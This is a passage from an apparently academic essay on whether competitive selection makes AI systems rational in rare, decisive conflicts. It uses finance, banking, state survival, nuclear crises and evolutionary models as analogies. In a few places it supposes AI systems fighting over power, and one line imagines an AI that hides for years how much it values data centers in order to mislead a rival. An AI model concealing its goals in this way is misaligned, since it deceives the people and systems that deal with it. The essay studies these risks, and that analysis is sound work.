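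The theorems also compare traders only with one another. If nobody's beliefs are correct, the trader with the lowest relative entropy wins, and prices settle at that trader's mistaken estimate. Prices may even have been more accurate before then. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* notes that markets that select the single most accurate trader lose the benefit of opposite errors canceling out. For example, suppose the true chance of a crash is 1 percent, and two equally rich traders put it at 0.5 and 1.5 percent. The price starts out exactly right, but in the long run it rises to 1.5 percent because the second trader's relative entropy is lower.

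This is not selection for rationality, since B maximizes expected utility perfectly and still loses. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) points out that some rational investment rules make wealth grow too slowly, so traders who use them can lose out to traders who follow irrational ones.

Firms can have a similar problem. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm maximizes the expected value of its dividends. Such a firm pays out everything it earns above a certain reserve, and eventually a run of losses exhausts that reserve. Firms that hold back more money have some chance of surviving forever, so after a long time nearly all the survivors are firms that did not maximize expected dividends. Selection can favor caution here because firms fail one at a time and leave others in business.

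### If the first crash closes the market

The theorems describe what happens as the number of years grows without limit. Suppose instead that the first crash closes the market for good. The market then lasts 100 years on average, and B gains on A in every year before the last. At any time before the crash, an observer would see B ahead and crash claims cheaper than ever, just as they would if B were right about the odds.

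Blume and Easley exclude traders who consider a possible event impossible, because such a trader would bet nothing on it and lose everything the first time it happened. If the event is a crash that ends the market, that trader does better than all the others until the crash.

If A's crash claims are honored at the end, A, who was right, gets nearly all the wealth, but by then there is nothing left to trade. If the crash destroys the courts and banks that would have enforced payment, A gets nothing. Traders who foresee this won't pay for crash claims, however likely they think a crash is. The market is then incomplete in practice, and Blume and Easley's 2006 paper shows that selection for accurate beliefs can fail in incomplete markets. Overoptimistic traders may bid up the price of an asset so far that rational traders prefer to spend more now and save less. That choice is correct given the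 rational traders' preferences, but it shrinks their wealth.

A decisive conflict between AI systems would resemble the crash that closes the market more than one that recurs. If preparing for it uses resources, as buying crash claims does for A, everyday competition disadvantages the best-prepared systems, at least until the conflict comes.

### Banks between crises

A and B never change their minds, but Guttentag and Herring (1986) argue in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* that a long calm makes bankers think more like B. They define disaster myopia as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of shocks, by which they mean very rare events that could do very great damage.

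Their explanation combines two habits that psychologists have observed. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which gets harder as the last crisis recedes. People also treat a probability as zero once it falls below some threshold, because managers can't attend to everything. A bank's estimate of the danger therefore declines after each crisis until the bank ignores it. Meanwhile the bank takes on more exposure and becomes less able to withstand a loss.

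Competition can also put lenders that prepare for rare losses at a disadvantage. Suppose a kind of loan loses 40 percent of its value in a crisis that comes once in 40 years. A prudent bank has to charge about one percentage point more interest each year to build a reserve for this loss. A bank that ignores the crisis can charge less and take the prudent bank's customers. Guttentag and Herring write that crises may be so infrequent that institutions which disregard them completely "may survive for decades," and that competition may drive the prudent ones out.

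Their first case is the growth of lending to foreign borrowers in the 1970s. In December 1982, four months after a debt crisis broke out, nine large American banks had exposures averaging 49 percent of their capital to Brazil and 45 percent to Mexico. Eight of the ten largest had lent more than their equity to five countries struggling to pay: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia. Three had lent more than twice their equity.

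These figures show that the banks were heavily exposed, but not that anyone had misjudged the odds. Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove a misjudgment when the true probability is unknown, even after the crisis. Bankers might also have taken these risks knowingly, because they expected a government rescue or because their pay depended on short-term results. Some loss of caution may also be reasonable, since a Bayesian's estimate of the risk of rare crises falls as the calm continues.

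Guttentag and Herring also explain why bankers may learn less from past crises than farmers learn from past floods. If a plain floods once every 25 years while its landscape and climate stay the same, a few centuries of records give a good estimate of the risk. But the causes of economic crises tend to change from one crisis to the next. AI systems change faster than banking does, so even several conflicts between them might not provide a useful record.

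### Track records that hide rare losses

Disaster myopia is an honest mistake, but people can also deliberately profit from the rarity of losses. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a fund manager with no skill can copy the record of a brilliant one.

Suppose the manager has $100 million in safe government bonds and wants to report a return 10 percent higher than the bonds alone would bring. He sells contracts that each pay $1 if a stock index falls below a certain level by a certain date. He chooses the level so that each contract sells for about 9.1 cents, and he raises $10 million by selling 110 million of them. The fund now has $110 million, just enough to pay every contract. The manager reports his extra 10 percent if the index stays above the level, but if it falls below, the buyers of the contracts take the whole $110 million.

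In effect the manager has sold insurance and reported the premiums as profit. In Foster and Young's model, the probability that he has to pay is no higher than the price of the contract, so he survives the year with a probability of at least 1/1.1, or 91 percent. If he does this every year, he survives ten years with a probability of at least (1/1.1)^10, or 38.6 percent. More generally, if x₁, x₂ and so on are the factors by which he wants to inflate each year's return, he succeeds for T years with a probability of at least

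1 / (x₁ · x₂ · … · x_T)

A manager content with an extra 2 percent a year would have at least an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years.

Until his fund collapses, his record is identical to that of a manager who can earn the extra 10 percent. Suppose one manager in ten has that ability and the other nine use the trick, with the minimum chance of success. After ten years, only about 22 percent of the managers with perfect records are skilled. Foster and Young note that a lucky manager who sincerely believes he can outsmart the market is just as dangerous to investors as a fraud. Developers who choose AI systems by their past results face the same difficulty if some of those systems do well by taking risks that seldom go wrong.

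The usual reforms of managers' pay don't solve the problem. Many funds charge a yearly fee of 2 percent of the fund plus 20 percent of any excess return. Under such a contract, the unskilled manager of a $100 million fund can expect to make over $40 million in ten years. If the bonus is postponed to the tenth year, he still has a 38.6 percent chance of receiving $43 million, which is worth about $17 million on average, in addition to his yearly fees. (The working paper gives $43 million as the expected value, but he receives that amount only if the fund survives.) Requiring him to put his own money into the fund doesn't deter him either. Penalties could, but he would have to deposit the money in advance. Penalties heavy enough to keep out unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk would also keep out skilled ones, who could earn more by investing the deposit themselves.

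*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, a paper in the *Journal of Finance*, notes that very rare, large losses seem especially well suited to disguising luck as skill.

### Firms under conditions they have not met

Rare events cause trouble for selection among ordinary firms, not only those that deal in financial risk. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, took up the argument that competition leaves only firms that maximize profits, and he returned to it in a 1982 book with Richard Nelson. Their model supports the argument under narrow conditions. If prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, one kind of firm earns the most, reinvests the most and comes to dominate.

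Nelson and Winter, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote, also raised the problem that the ranking of decision rules by profitability "may not be invariant with respect to market conditions." A bakery that keeps two months' flour in a warehouse has higher costs than a rival that buys flour every morning. As long as the mill delivers on time, the rival can sell cheaper bread and may drive the careful bakery out of business. Selection then favors the bakery that performs better while the mill is working, but that bakery will have no flour if the mill shuts for six weeks.

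This is the market version of P1. Competition improves a firm's responses to conditions that firms have already faced, but it improves responses to other conditions only if the same habits happen to work there.

Competition itself can also change the conditions firms face. In a 2002 paper, Blume and Easley let prices respond as some firms grew and others shrank. The ranking of firms by profit changed with prices, and inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had objected in 1957 that economists who believe in profit maximization because of selection should model selection itself, since it leads to profit maximization only in certain circumstances.

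### How markets price events they have not seen

People in markets still put prices on events that have never happened. Insurers quote premiums for disasters that none of their customers has suffered, and regulators require banks to hold capital against losses larger than any the banks have had. Guttentag and Herring's account of probability helps explain how. People can learn the odds of an event from a long record or from understanding its causes. For example, they can know a fair coin's chance of landing heads without tossing it. Estimates based on causes come from foresight, and selection plays a part only if outcomes later reward the people who made them.

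Insurance companies cover both frequent and rare losses. A company that charges too little for house fires soon loses money, so it has to raise its premiums or close. If it charges too little for a catastrophe that would strike all its customers at once, the low premiums attract business every year until the catastrophe happens. Before then, the company has no losses to show whether the premium is high enough, so it has to rely on its reasoning about the risk.

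Capital rules reflect regulators' foresight. The rules also weaken the selection against prudence, because a reckless bank that must hold the same reserves as its careful rivals cannot undercut them as easily. However, regulators can forget the last crisis as readily as bankers can.

A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in a crisis that someone has imagined. The test relies on foresight, but it can also create selection. If a bank that does badly must raise money or cut its lending, the result affects it much as a real loss would, and banks that are good at passing gain an advantage. Those banks become better prepared for the imagined crisis, but not necessarily for a different one.

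Investors who reason ahead can act before any firm has failed. Blume and Easley observe that in complete markets, investors with correct expectations would never give money to firms that don't maximize profits. Those firms would never open, so only profit maximizers would survive, but because of the investors' knowledge rather than selection among firms. Foster and Young's advice to investors also relies on foresight. Someone who can examine a fund's contracts can see that a fall in the index would wipe out the fund before it happens.

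A trader who foresees a crash can sometimes profit before it comes. If other people start to worry, long-term contracts that pay out in a crash rise in price, and the trader can sell them at a gain. But this rewards forecasting other people's opinions, which may be wrong about the crash.

Traders with foresight may also have little influence on prices by the time a crash comes. A estimates the odds correctly from the first day, but after a century without a crash A holds only 27 percent of the wealth, so A's estimate has only a 27 percent weight in the price.

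## What makes a conflict decisive, and why its outcome teaches little

A war between advanced AI systems would probably be rare, one-shot, high-stakes and unprecedented. It is easy to treat these as one property, but ordinary life offers examples of each without the others:

- **Rare.** A royal flush turns up about once in 650,000 five-card poker hands. The players may be betting pennies, they will meet again next week, and people have seen plenty of royal flushes before.
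- **One-shot.** A tourist haggles over a scarf in a city he will never visit again. Little money is at stake, and the seller has the same argument with another tourist every hour.
- **High-stakes.** Two pilots land an airliner with 300 people on board. They landed one yesterday and will land another tomorrow.
- **Unprecedented.** A family tries a card game that one of the children has just invented. Nothing depends on the result, and they can play again after supper.

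Selection can work on a scarf seller who never haggles with the same customer twice. A seller who always gives in too early loses money on one stranger after another and eventually closes. High stakes can speed up selection, since a bad landing ends a pilot's career faster than a bad sale ends a seller's. But rarity slows selection, especially if the event strikes a whole population at once.

Only a lack of precedent blocks selection completely, because it leaves no outcomes to select on. This usually ends with the first conflict of a kind, which provides a result to learn from. But if that conflict settles who holds power everywhere, there may be no later one in which anyone could apply the lesson.

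Whether a conflict has a precedent depends partly on how we describe it. A war between two AI systems would be the first of its kind, but also one more dispute over something two parties want. These looser precedents help if the rules that worked in the old disputes also work in the new one. Similarly, a child who is good at whist will probably do well at a new card game.

### One result is weak evidence

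Suppose two rules for fighting compete, and the better rule wins each contest with a probability of 60 percent. If they meet in a single decisive contest, the worse rule is the only survivor 40 percent of the time. A longer series makes that mistake less likely:

| Number of contests | Chance that the worse rule wins most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | 2% |

Suppose an observer knows that the better rule wins 60 percent of contests, but not which rule is better. After one contest, the observer should be only 60 percent confident that the winner has the better rule. To be more than 95 percent confident, the observer needs to see one rule lead by eight wins, which takes about 37 contests on average.

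Real contenders differ in many ways besides the rule they follow. The winner of a war may have had more computers, better allies or an earlier start, and one result can't show which of these mattered.

Victory is also a poor measure of whether it was wise to fight. In the earlier example of two states disputing a territory worth 100, each side loses 20 by fighting, and war is worth 40 to State A on average, while a peaceful split gives A 60. But if A fights and wins, it ends up with 80 instead of 60, and anyone who judges its choice by this one war will think it was right to fight.

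### Estimating an unfamiliar opponent

Each side has to estimate its chance of winning to decide whether to fight or settle. In the territory example, each side will accept any share worth at least as much to it as fighting. If A puts its chance at 0.8 and B puts its chance at 0.7, A wants at least 60 and B wants at least 50, so no division of 100 satisfies both. A peaceful split exists only if the two estimates add up to no more than 1.4. Since the true chances add up to 1, the two sides can be somewhat overconfident and still make peace.

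In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind between people and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and the two sides might analyze the same information very differently. The first two problems would also affect a war between two AI systems, though systems built in similar ways might at least interpret the evidence alike.

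The opponent's willingness to fight is also hard to judge. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni imagines an AI, Alice, trying to predict another, Bob, from his past decisions. Those decisions depended on Bob's beliefs about other agents at the time, which have probably changed since. The stakes may also have been much lower, and the setting less lawless. For example, if Bob has settled 10,000 contract disputes peacefully, he may have done so because he is fair-minded or because a court would otherwise have punished him. Both explanations fit every case, but they lead to opposite predictions about Bob's behavior when there is no court.

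### Choosing among acceptable settlements

Even if both sides know each other's strength exactly, they still have to agree on one of several settlements that both would prefer to war. In the following version of Chicken, two AI systems, A and B, claim the same resource. Each must commit to yielding or holding firm before it knows what the other has done. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
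|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A holds firm** | 80, 20 | −100, −100 |

Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B holding firm. Holding firm is worth 80 − 180*q* to A, and yielding is worth 50 − 30*q*, so A does better by holding firm if *q* is below 0.2.

If each system puts the other's chance of holding firm at 0.1, it expects 62 from holding firm and 47 from yielding. Both therefore hold firm and get −100, although either would have got 20 by yielding alone. Each acts rationally given its beliefs, which are badly wrong. The two systems have never met in such a conflict, so they have no results that could have corrected those beliefs.

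DiGiovanni explains why Alice and Bob might still clash even if they can make binding commitments and read each other's on a trusted server. Bob can avoid a clash by reading Alice's commitment before making his own. But Alice can include a clause that demands more from anyone who looked first, since such a person is probably planning to adapt to her. Bob may then prefer not to look. He also can't safely commit to lowering his demand if the two demands clash, because Alice can include a clause that exploits that. DiGiovanni claims only that the ability to make commitments doesn't rule out a clash, not that one is inevitable.

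### Would more capable agents agree?

Torges, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, argues that greater bargaining skill doesn't solve the problem, because reasonable rules for dividing gains can lead to different settlements. For instance, one settlement might give A 90 and B 30, while another gives each of them 55. If A has committed to the larger total, and so to the first settlement, and B has committed to equality, and so to the second, they may fight even though either settlement would leave both better off than war. They could look for a higher rule to choose between the two, but any such rule would favor one side, so they would have to bargain over that as well.

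Torges also suggests that a system may have learned a rule such as "never take less than half" because the rule worked well in training or because the system imitated people who reject unfair offers.

Selection does help systems learn to agree with the partners they train with. Torges points out that failing to agree usually lowers the reward in training, so a system tends to learn rules that suit those partners. Two developers who train their systems separately may end up with sets of rules that each work well in their own training but are incompatible with each other, like driving on the left and driving on the right.

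Experiments with people offer a loose comparison. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Torges cites research by Henrich and colleagues in which average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 percent. Most studies find that people cooperate less with players from other cultures than with players from their own, but Torges treats this as weak evidence, because distrust of strangers could have the same effect.

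DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* disputes that selection will eventually give all advanced agents the same decision theory (a general rule for evaluating choices), and that agents who share one will bargain alike. Agents with the same theory can still describe a situation differently, attend to different evidence, or take different shortcuts when an exact calculation is too long. There may also be no single best bargaining strategy for selection to find, because what works depends on the other agents. For example, holding firm works well when nine in ten opponents yield, but not when half of them hold firm. Two systems with different histories of small disputes could therefore each be well adapted to their own past and still bargain badly with each other.

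The opposing view is that capable agents will find a fair solution. One proposal is to make a fair demand and to reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. Suppose an agent considers an even split of 100 fair and accepts a demand for 80 only 60 percent of the time. If a rejection leaves both sides with nothing, an opponent that demands 80 gets 48 on average and would do better to ask for 50. This policy works well against an opponent that knows about it and responds to it, but less well against one that has already committed to demanding 80 because it expects most agents to give in.

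Yudkowsky proposed a procedure for agents who disagree about what is fair. Each side starts with the settlement it considers fair, then offers a series of alternatives, each somewhat worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. The agents should meet somewhere in the middle. They waste a little of what they could have shared, but they don't fight, and neither gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness. DiGiovanni grants these advantages but asks whether both sides would agree to use the procedure. An aggressive agent may expect its rival to back down from the threat of war. If the procedure removes that threat, the rival may demand more, so the aggressive agent may refuse to take part.

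A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay thought that most of these problems could be left to the AI systems, which would be good at decision theory, have strong reasons to avoid war, and know their own situation better than people do now. Torges allows that many agents may be reasonable enough to work out a shared standard through discussion. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to confidence that they always will, partly because, as Clifton also warned, agents may be able to start such a conflict before they have thought carefully about it.

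Agents are more likely to converge when facts about the world determine the right answer. Two engineers who have never met can calculate the same load for a bridge, but they may drive on different sides of the road because that depends on convention. Similar training data might still give AI systems shared conventions. If it doesn't, rational agents could still go to war, so this danger doesn't show that P3 is true.

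### Selection among states

States have fought over survival for centuries, so they provide a partial test. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes states behave alike, because those that fail to protect themselves suffer and others copy the methods of the successful.

There have been many failures to learn from. Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared, according to a review of the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's book *State Death*. Spread evenly over two centuries, that is roughly one state in 300 each year. Some of them merged peacefully rather than losing a contest, but these deaths mostly left other states in place to draw lessons.

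Even so, survival does not seem to have depended much on strength. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, estimated how a state's risk of dying varied with its power, alliances and location, and found only a "tenuous" relationship between power and survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. A well-governed country between two rival empires may therefore disappear while a badly governed island survives. The study measured power and position, not rationality, so it doesn't show that good judgment was useless, but it gives reason to doubt that survival is a sign of good judgment.

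She also found that conquest and occupation almost stopped eliminating states after 1945. In her book, she attributes this to a norm against conquest that the United States upheld. If she is right, many states have survived since then because of a rule that protects the weak, and their survival is weak evidence of how they would do without it. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reports similar findings in a review of newer work by the political scientist Lemke, who also counted groups that hold territory without recognition, such as Somaliland. Defeat raised the risk of death, as Waltz would expect, but overall the results fitted a society of states with common rules better than a pure contest for power.

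The death of a state isn't always final, either. In *Before Colonization*, Butcher and Griffiths count nineteenth-century non-Western states. Many of those that "died," including Korea and Cambodia, later returned, usually at the end of colonial rule, according to the *Asian Review of Books*. Few defeats of states have been as decisive as the conflict at issue here.

Waltz's argument is most convincing for things states do often, such as raising taxes and equipping armies. A government can see that its neighbor's artillery works and buy the same guns, but it can't copy a successful way of ending a nuclear war, because nobody has ever had to end one.

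### Nuclear crises

No two nuclear-armed states have exchanged nuclear strikes. When the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, Japan had none. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, the economist David Pearce (1984) gave nuclear war between superpowers as an example of a situation "for which no precedents exist." He was criticizing the idea that rational players can always work out each other's strategies. If a player has more than one reasonable strategy, the other may guess wrong, and in a nuclear war there would be no earlier cases to learn from.

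The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how close two governments can come to a war that neither wants. In October 1962 the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States put a naval blockade around the island. Torges suggests that both governments would probably have preferred even complete surrender to global nuclear war. They avoided war through a bargain in which Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, while Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

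Such crises provide some evidence about how leaders handle confrontations, but the evidence is weak as long as every crisis ends the same way. Suppose 20 nuclear crises all end without war. The chance of this would be 82 percent if each crisis carried a 1 percent risk of war, and 36 percent if each carried a 5 percent risk. An observer who initially considered these two estimates equally likely should still think there is about a 30 percent chance that the higher one is right. A leader whose methods carry the higher risk may therefore leave office with a reputation for steady nerves.

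None of the crises reached a first nuclear strike, so they provide no evidence of how decisions made after one would turn out. Governments have plans for limited strikes and for stopping a war before it destroys everything. Officers have rehearsed these plans, and people may be promoted for writing the ones that look best in exercises. But no one knows whether an opponent would recognize a limited strike as limited. According to Goldstein, limits in war depend on similarities that each side expects the other to respect, such as both having cities they want to protect. AI systems might have no cities or civilians, so human customs for limiting war might not help them.

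### Learning from near misses

Crises provide another kind of evidence. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba. The submarine, which carried a nuclear torpedo, surfaced without firing it, and accounts differ on how close its captain came to doing so. People may conclude from this that such encounters are very dangerous, or that sensible officers can be trusted to handle them.

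James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz discussed this ambiguity in a 1991 paper, *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, where they asked how organizations can learn from events that have happened once or not at all. One of their answers was to study near-accidents, as airlines do when two planes almost collide. They noted that an avoided collision is evidence both that the danger is real and that the precautions work.

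A calculation shows how much depends on what people record. A chemical plant is equally likely to be safe or dangerous:

- In a safe plant, a valve fails in 10 percent of years, and one failure in ten causes an explosion.
- In a dangerous plant, a valve fails in half of all years, and half of the failures cause an explosion.

This year a valve fails but nothing explodes, which has a 9 percent chance of happening in a safe plant and a 25 percent chance in a dangerous one. A manager who takes the failure into account should therefore raise the probability that the plant is dangerous from 50 to 74 percent, but one who records only that there was no explosion will lower it to 43 percent.

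Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that people and organizations tend to count a near miss as a success and then feel safer, regardless of the statistics. In one of their experiments, students directed a simulated vehicle from day to day, using estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer. Their payoffs gave them a reason to take the decisions seriously. Both groups saw data on past failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses, which isolates the effect of that paragraph. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that near misses lead people to take more risk afterwards. However, a student who wrecks a simulated vehicle loses little and might be more careful in a real crisis.

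The effect also depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and consider hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. People who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger next time, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions. For example, a family whose house escaped a hurricane may decide that the house is strong, or may notice that a tree fell a yard from the bedroom.

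Some organizations work hard to learn the more cautious lesson. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes near misses in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation as early warnings, because they expose a weakness before it causes an accident. But effort may not be enough, since *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* found that learning from near misses was much more difficult than expected. That study covered one nursing organization in China and relied largely on staff members' memories, so its results may not apply widely.

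Near misses can therefore teach agents that can reason about what might have happened, but selection by results depends only on the scores. In the game of Chicken above, an agent that holds firm gets 80 if its opponent yields, whether the opponent yields at once or with a second to spare. That is the highest score in the table, so a process that copies high scorers will copy this agent. For a close call to count against the agent, someone has to notice it and lower the score, which requires estimating how likely the opponent was to hold firm.

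## The reply that rationality learned in frequent situations carries over

A pharmacist who has learned to calculate doses from a patient's weight can do so for a new drug without first making mistakes with it. If agents generalize in the same way, there is reason to doubt P3, the premise that traits favored elsewhere do not reliably yield rational behavior in decisive conflicts.

Ordinary situations differ so much that an agent with a separate rule for each would often face one that its rules didn't cover. Selection may therefore favor a general ability to work out what others want, estimate the odds and compare outcomes. A decisive conflict requires the same steps. Unlike building a nest above flood level, which helps only in a flood, general reasoning is useful every day, so selection can maintain it however rare wars are.

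### Correlated response

Quantitative genetics has a standard formula for how selection on some traits changes others:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation, and β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly. G contains the heritable variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair. A covariance is positive if agents who are above average in one trait tend to be above average in the other. Let trait 1 be good judgment in everyday disputes and trait 2 good judgment in a decisive conflict. Then

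Δz₂ = G₁₂ · β₁ + G₂₂ · β₂

If no decisive conflict has happened and the second trait makes no difference in peacetime, the selection on that trait, β₂, is zero. The change in the trait is then Δz₂ = G₁₂ · β₁, the covariance times the selection on the frequent trait. Biologists call this a correlated response.

Suppose we measure both traits in standard deviations, so each has a variance of 1. An agent one standard deviation better than average in everyday disputes leaves 50 percent more copies than average, so β₁ is 0.5. In the last column of the table, we assume that good judgment about war slightly reduces the number of copies an agent leaves in peacetime, with β₂ at −0.1.

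| Covariance | Change in judgment about war per generation | The same, if that judgment is a burden in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.3 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The reply is right if the covariance between success in everyday disputes and good judgment about war is 0.8. Ten generations of everyday disputes would then improve judgment about war by four standard deviations, provided the covariance stayed the same. If the covariance is zero, only drift changes that judgment, and if it is −0.3, selection for success in everyday disputes makes agents steadily worse at handling a war. If good judgment about war is a burden, the covariance has to exceed 0.2 for selection to improve that judgment.

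Much of the disagreement about P3 therefore concerns the size and sign of one number. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require watching many agents in decisive conflicts.

Two traits can both draw on intelligence without rising together. Biologists illustrate this with houses and cars. Across a whole city, families with bigger houses tend to have better cars, because some families are richer than others. But among families with the same income, those who spend more on the house have less left for the car. AI systems that differ mainly in overall ability would resemble the whole city. But competition may leave a few systems with similar ability and similar computing budgets, which differ mainly in what their developers trained them to do best. Those systems would be more like the families with equal incomes.

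### Why selection might produce goals instead of rules

The economist Arthur Robson has asked why natural selection would give animals anything as general as a utility function. Part of his answer, in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), is that a few utilities can replace many separate rules. An animal that chooses between pairs of foods could have a rule for each pair, or it could have a utility for each food and pick the food with the higher one. With 100 foods, it would need 4,950 rules but only 100 utilities. The utilities would also let it choose between two foods that none of its ancestors ever met together.

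In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) compare natural selection to a firm's owner and the animal to its manager. The owner has longer experience, but the manager knows today's conditions. Generations of ancestors have tested how much a varied diet matters, but only the living animal can see which hillside has berries this week. It is therefore efficient for the animal to inherit the goal and choose the means.

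Animals may leave more offspring by pursuing goals other than fitness itself. Suppose option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal that tries each option once, keeps the one that produced more offspring and breaks ties at random will settle on B a third of the time. It will average 1.56 offspring from its final choice, while an animal born with a taste for A will average 1.67. Selection therefore favors inherited tastes, such as those for food and warmth, which reflect what helped many ancestors. These tastes can mislead an animal under new conditions, as when a moth circles a lamp.

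*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) gives the formal argument. An individual chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown odds, like a gambler with two slot machines. A simple rule of thumb that uses the right utility function adapts quickly to any odds and leads to the best result for evolution. Conversely, any rule that achieves the best result for all possible odds must behave as if it contained that utility function. Robson's survey article mentions an experiment in which great tits faced a choice of this kind. The birds gave up some food early on to learn about the odds, and they came within 5 percent of the highest payoff theoretically possible.

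These results support the reply for unfamiliar odds, but the model gives the individual many tries. A gambler with 1,000 pulls can use 20 on the worse machine and lose little, whereas an agent in a decisive conflict gets one try. Robson's rule of thumb also contains no beliefs about probabilities, because repeated tries make them unnecessary. An agent that must decide once needs such beliefs, and nothing in the model selects for accurate ones. The outcomes in the model are also familiar, and only the odds are new. A system that has won and lost thousands of contracts has no comparable experience of losing all power to a rival.

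Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson overlooks other products of evolution, such as specialized mental modules and quick, simple rules. If minds consist largely of these, much less may carry over. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* supports Robson's side with the argument that every special rule has a complexity cost, and these costs add up over all the kinds of interaction an agent meets. The total may be high enough for selection to favor agents that consistently optimize one utility function, which may include concern for others. For example, if each special rule costs 1 unit and a general procedure costs 30, the general procedure has the lower total cost for an agent that meets more than 30 kinds of interaction. An agent with that procedure can then apply it to a war at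 little extra cost.

### Learning what opponents want

When two groups of vervet monkeys fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys scatter. That monkey may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have given the call by accident during a fight and repeated it because it worked. Only a monkey that understands the others' fear could invent a different trick for a new situation.

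In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, a 2014 manuscript published as a journal article in 2016, Robalino and Robson use this example to introduce a model of how selection could favor the first kind. In the model's simplest version, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then chooses between the two outcomes on that side. The four outcomes are drawn at random from a pool that keeps growing. Players know their own preferences but not each other's.

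Naive players treat each new game as a separate problem. Sophisticated players watch what second movers choose and infer what they like. If second movers took apples over pears in one game and figs over dates in another, a sophisticated first mover can predict their choices in a new game with all four fruits. With 20 outcomes there are 160,000 possible games but only 190 pairs of outcomes to learn about, so the sophisticated player learns much faster.

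Whether this advantage matters depends on how quickly new outcomes appear. When the pool contains M outcomes, the players get about M^α games before the next one appears, so a low α means rapid change. Robalino and Robson prove that if α is between 1 and 3, sophisticated players who use their knowledge well eventually take over the population, even if sophistication carries a small penalty. With 20 outcomes, this means between 20 and 8,000 games per new outcome, although the theorem strictly applies only as the pool grows without limit. Even sophisticated players can't keep up with faster change. If change is slower, naive players have already met most games and may win if thinking carries a penalty.

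The last case agrees with a 1993 model by Dale Stahl, in which the game never changes. Players who do no reasoning but happen to have the right strategy can survive alongside the clever ones, and can even drive the clever ones out if cleverness itself lowers fitness. In Robalino and Robson's model, the advantage of cleverness depends on players constantly meeting new games and losing whenever they handle them badly. Meeting an unfamiliar game is therefore a frequent situation, and selection acts in the usual way on how players handle it, as P1 requires.

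The model therefore supports transfer to a decisive conflict if that conflict is new in the same way as earlier games. In the model, only the combination of outcomes changes, except that one new outcome is occasionally added. The order of moves stays fixed, and players always know how much they would like each outcome. Robalino and Robson acknowledge that this novelty is limited and add that evolution could not deal with "completely unrestricted novelty."

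Robalino and Robson also assume that players are matched at random from large populations, so no individual gains by hiding what it wants. This assumption matters more when there are few contenders. They point out that with a single player in each role, a player might choose against its own preferences to mislead the other. One of a handful of leading AI systems would have this motive. For example, a system that expects to fight over data centers one day might spend years acting as if it hardly cared about them.

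Agents may also choose not to learn what their opponent wants. Robson and Robalino's 2025 chapter describes a result by Grauer and Kuzmics about games of conflict in which a player can give up a small amount of payoff to learn the opponent's preferences. However small that amount, the probability that a player gives it up stays away from zero and one, so some players enter the conflict without knowing those preferences.

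### Experiments on transfer between games

Robson and Robalino also describe an experiment they published with Erik Kimbrough in 2017. Participants played two-stage games like those in the model, with a cash payoff for each outcome. First movers saw what second movers had chosen in earlier rounds. After round 15, the experimenters excluded games in which the first mover had an obviously best choice, and after round 30 they also excluded games that a simple averaging rule would solve. These exclusions made success harder to explain by anything other than learning the second movers' preferences. First movers still chose well more and more often. Their choices suggest that they were learning those preferences, though they paid more attention to their own opponents than to the public record.

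The new games in this experiment used the same fixed set of outcomes as the old ones, so players had to generalize only a little. The theory behind the experiment has a similar limit. It gives the number of examples a player needs to choose correctly in, say, 99 percent of games from the same pool. A player could meet that standard and still choose wrongly in every war, if wars made up less than 1 percent of the pool.

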